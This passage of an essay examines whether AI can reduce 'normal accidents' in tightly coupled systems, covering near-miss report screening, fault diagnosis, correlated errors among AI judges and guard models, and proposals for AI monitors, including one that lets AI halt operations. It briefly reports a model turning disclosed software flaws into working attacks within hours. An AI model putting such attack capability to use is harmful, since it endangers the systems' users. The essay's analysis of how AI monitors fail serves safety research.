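Meanwhile, the search for flaws has tightened one kind of coupling, because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. NOVA's developers estimate that companies take an average of 55 days to install a repair. Nobody has yet shown that the search for flaws has reduced the number of accidents, or even break-ins.

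### Reading near-miss reports

A language model could read every near-miss report an industry produces, but the difficulty was sometimes telling which reports mattered, not finding time to read them. Before Three Mile Island, US utilities sent regulators about 2,000 event reports a year. At an hour each, one person could have read them all in about a year.

Comparing reports is a better use of AI, because 2,000 reports form almost two million pairs, too many for people to check. Two months after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received an analysis of the same sequence of events. A model might have connected the analysis with the incident.

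False alarms would limit the benefit. Suppose an industry files 100,000 reports a year and 100 of them describe a serious danger. A model flags 95 percent of the serious reports and 5 percent of the others. Staff then receive 5,090 flagged reports, of which 95 are serious. Searching through 5,090 reports is much better than searching through 100,000, but staff who find a real danger in fewer than one report in fifty may stop looking carefully.

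Efforts to sort software flaws provide some evidence of what is possible. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But it is harder to judge how serious a flaw is than whether it exists. In Anthropic's checked sample, the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

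These demonstrations do not show that AI has reduced accidents in any industry by helping it learn from near misses. A fair test would give a model only the reports that people had before an accident and ask it to rank the dangers. Famous accidents are unsuitable because the model's training data probably includes accounts of them.

### Diagnosing faults in time

In a tightly coupled system, faster diagnosis has much the same effect as adding slack. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve leaked for 140 minutes. An AI that compared all the readings might have inferred a leak at the top of the pressurizer from the falling pressure and rising water level, but it would have had to reject the indicator that showed the valve as closed.

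Anthropic reports one example of timely detection, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account. This one case doesn't show how many frauds the model missed or how many honest transfers it delayed. Pausing a payment is also usually safer than pausing a reaction in a plant.

An AI could also raise the average success rate while lowering it in the cases that concern Perrow. Suppose that operators working alone diagnose half of all emergencies in time, whether familiar or not. An AI diagnoses 80 percent of familiar faults but only 30 percent of unfamiliar combinations, and the operators always follow it. If nine emergencies in ten are familiar, the overall success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent. The plant has fewer accidents in total, but the operators now fail in 70 percent of unfamiliar emergencies instead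 of 50 percent. To avoid this, the AI would need to recognize unfamiliar faults, and operators would need enough practice to take over.

### Making simpler designs cheaper

AI could also make safer designs cheaper. In the earlier reactor example, a looser design would have saved the owner $1.8 million a year in expected losses but cost $4 million, so the owner rejected it. If AI reduced the cost of the design below $1.8 million, even a selfish owner would adopt it without any change in the law.

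This is most plausible for software. Ron and colleagues used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote the interceptor program. The agents attempted 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. If code is this easy to produce, a company could write the one small function it needs instead of importing a large package whose flaws it would share with thousands of other users. The company would then have to find and fix its own mistakes.

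AI might reduce the cost of designing a second cooling circuit, but cheaper code does not make the circuit cheaper to build. Cheaper code also makes it easier to add features and connections, so whether systems become simpler depends on how their owners use the savings. So far there is no evidence that AI has made hazardous systems simpler.

### The cost of another safeguard

An AI safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest of the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how a badly formatted update to a popular security scanner, which was meant to protect computers, stopped them around the world in 2024 and disrupted transport and financial markets. An AI monitor that can shut down equipment could cause a similar failure, especially if many plants used the same one.

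Owners may also respond to the safety gains by taking more risk. If an AI monitor halves the chance of an accident in each batch of a chemical and the plant then makes twice as many batches, the yearly risk hardly changes. Rasmussen expected people to use up safety margins in this way. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, when a project is late, managers often make up the time by cutting the time for safety work.

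One remedy is to decide in advance how a gain in reliability may be used. Large internet companies set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail, and teams delay new features when they exceed it. This gives engineers an agreed reason to resist pressure to launch, but it also lets teams make riskier changes to a more reliable service. Allowing those changes is sensible for a website that can recover from an outage, but much less so for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

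### When AI reviewers fail together

AI safeguards that combine models from different companies may still fail together, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one dataset, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

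Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one statistical measure, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes.

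These results give a rough value for *b*, the common share of failures in the redundancy formula. If each judge is wrong in 8 percent of cases and the correlation is 0.56, two judges are wrong together in about 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.64 percent if they were independent. The formula gives the same joint error rate when *b* is about 58 percent, far above the 10 percent assumed in the earlier example. Under that formula, adding more judges could not reduce the joint error rate below about 4.6 percent.

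The figure for safety reviews could be higher or lower, since choosing the better of two responses is a different task from finding a hazard. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark, because accurate models would all be marked wrong wherever the official answer was wrong.

Mixing different kinds of models can help. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and smaller ones with public weights had an average correlation of only 0.07. The smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, but at these rates a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong in about 3.6 percent of cases, less often than two leading models would be. However, mixing models produces more false alarms. A simple majority vote can also lose the benefit, because the three leading models were 93.3 percent accurate when voting together, while a mixed group of eleven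 was 91.5 percent accurate.

The interceptor programs had the same problem. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The main cause was a geometric shortcut: many programs calculated the circle passing through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language or the agent did not reliably prevent this mistake.

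Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 came from a single very bad program, which the other two can easily outvote. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. The programs people wrote in 1986 also tended to fail on the same inputs, so replacing AI with people would not guarantee independent failures either.

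### Making people and AI reliable together

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues for making the whole organization reliable, not just its AI. He draws three lessons from the Berkeley group's research. The first is that people and AI should together form a high reliability organization, in which the AI watches for anomalies and near misses, including in its own behavior, and passes each problem to the person best able to handle it. The second is that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. The third is that AI should also monitor the people, and be able to halt operations if it detects overconfidence or complacency.

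Dietterich illustrates the second lesson with face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 wanted people, but it also gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Officers at an event can check each alarm before acting on it. Dietterich doubts that any organization could make face recognition safe in a police body camera, because an officer facing someone who may be armed can't check the alarm first.

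This test is useful because it directs attention to how much time and information people have. The third lesson is riskier because halting is not always safe. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and a mistaken halt could start an accident. Dietterich also recommends building AI from diverse models, but this will help less than he hoped if accurate models make the same errors. His proposal draws on high reliability organizations, and researchers still disagree about what explains their good records.

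*Unsafe at any AUC* shares Dietterich's focus on the whole organization but warns against treating a safety culture as something a company can install. It objects to delegating safety to filters and "guard models", which check another model's output, because safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. It recommends giving critics a formal role, but notes that an appointed critic achieves little without independence, access to information and influence over decisions. The same applies to an AI reviewer, since even a more accurate one will not prevent an accident if managers can ignore its warnings whenever a deadline approaches.

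The critique draws its lessons from past disasters, which cannot show how much each practice reduces risk. Better evidence would come from comparing accident rates in similar organizations before and after they adopted AI monitoring, and from examining how they responded to its alarms.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put less weight on predicting accidents. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and keep functioning. Their measures fall into four groups:

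- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labor markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government
- defenses that help whatever becomes of AI, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, for example by releasing models openly

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the last group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously favor it because concentration creates single points of failure. If many services depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can attack them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

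Resilience suits Perrow's theory because it does not require anyone to foresee a particular combination of failures. But spreading AI among more companies may provide less protection than it appears to, because models from different companies share many errors. Resilience can stop a local accident from becoming a global one, but it cannot help after an accident that kills everyone.

### The risk that remains

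Even a small remaining structural risk matters to the time of perils argument, which requires existential risk to become very low and stay there. Suppose, as an illustration, that better knowledge and incentives eventually removed every existential risk except a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic normal accident. Humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years.

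In Thorstad's model, the expected value of the future would be about 9.5 times the value of one century if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, and 999 times if it were 0.1 percent a century. The table compares a constant remaining risk with one that keeps falling.

| Yearly risk (illustrative) | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
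| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 90% | 82% | 82% |

A single tenfold reduction in risk gives humanity ten times as long, on average, before a catastrophe, but the chance of surviving still shrinks toward zero unless the risk keeps falling fast enough. AI could help by finding dangerous interactions and making them easier to remove, but it would have to do this faster than people and AI create new connections. Another way to lower the remaining risk is to limit the harm an accident can do, either by dismantling the most dangerous systems or by separating them so that no single failure can endanger everyone.
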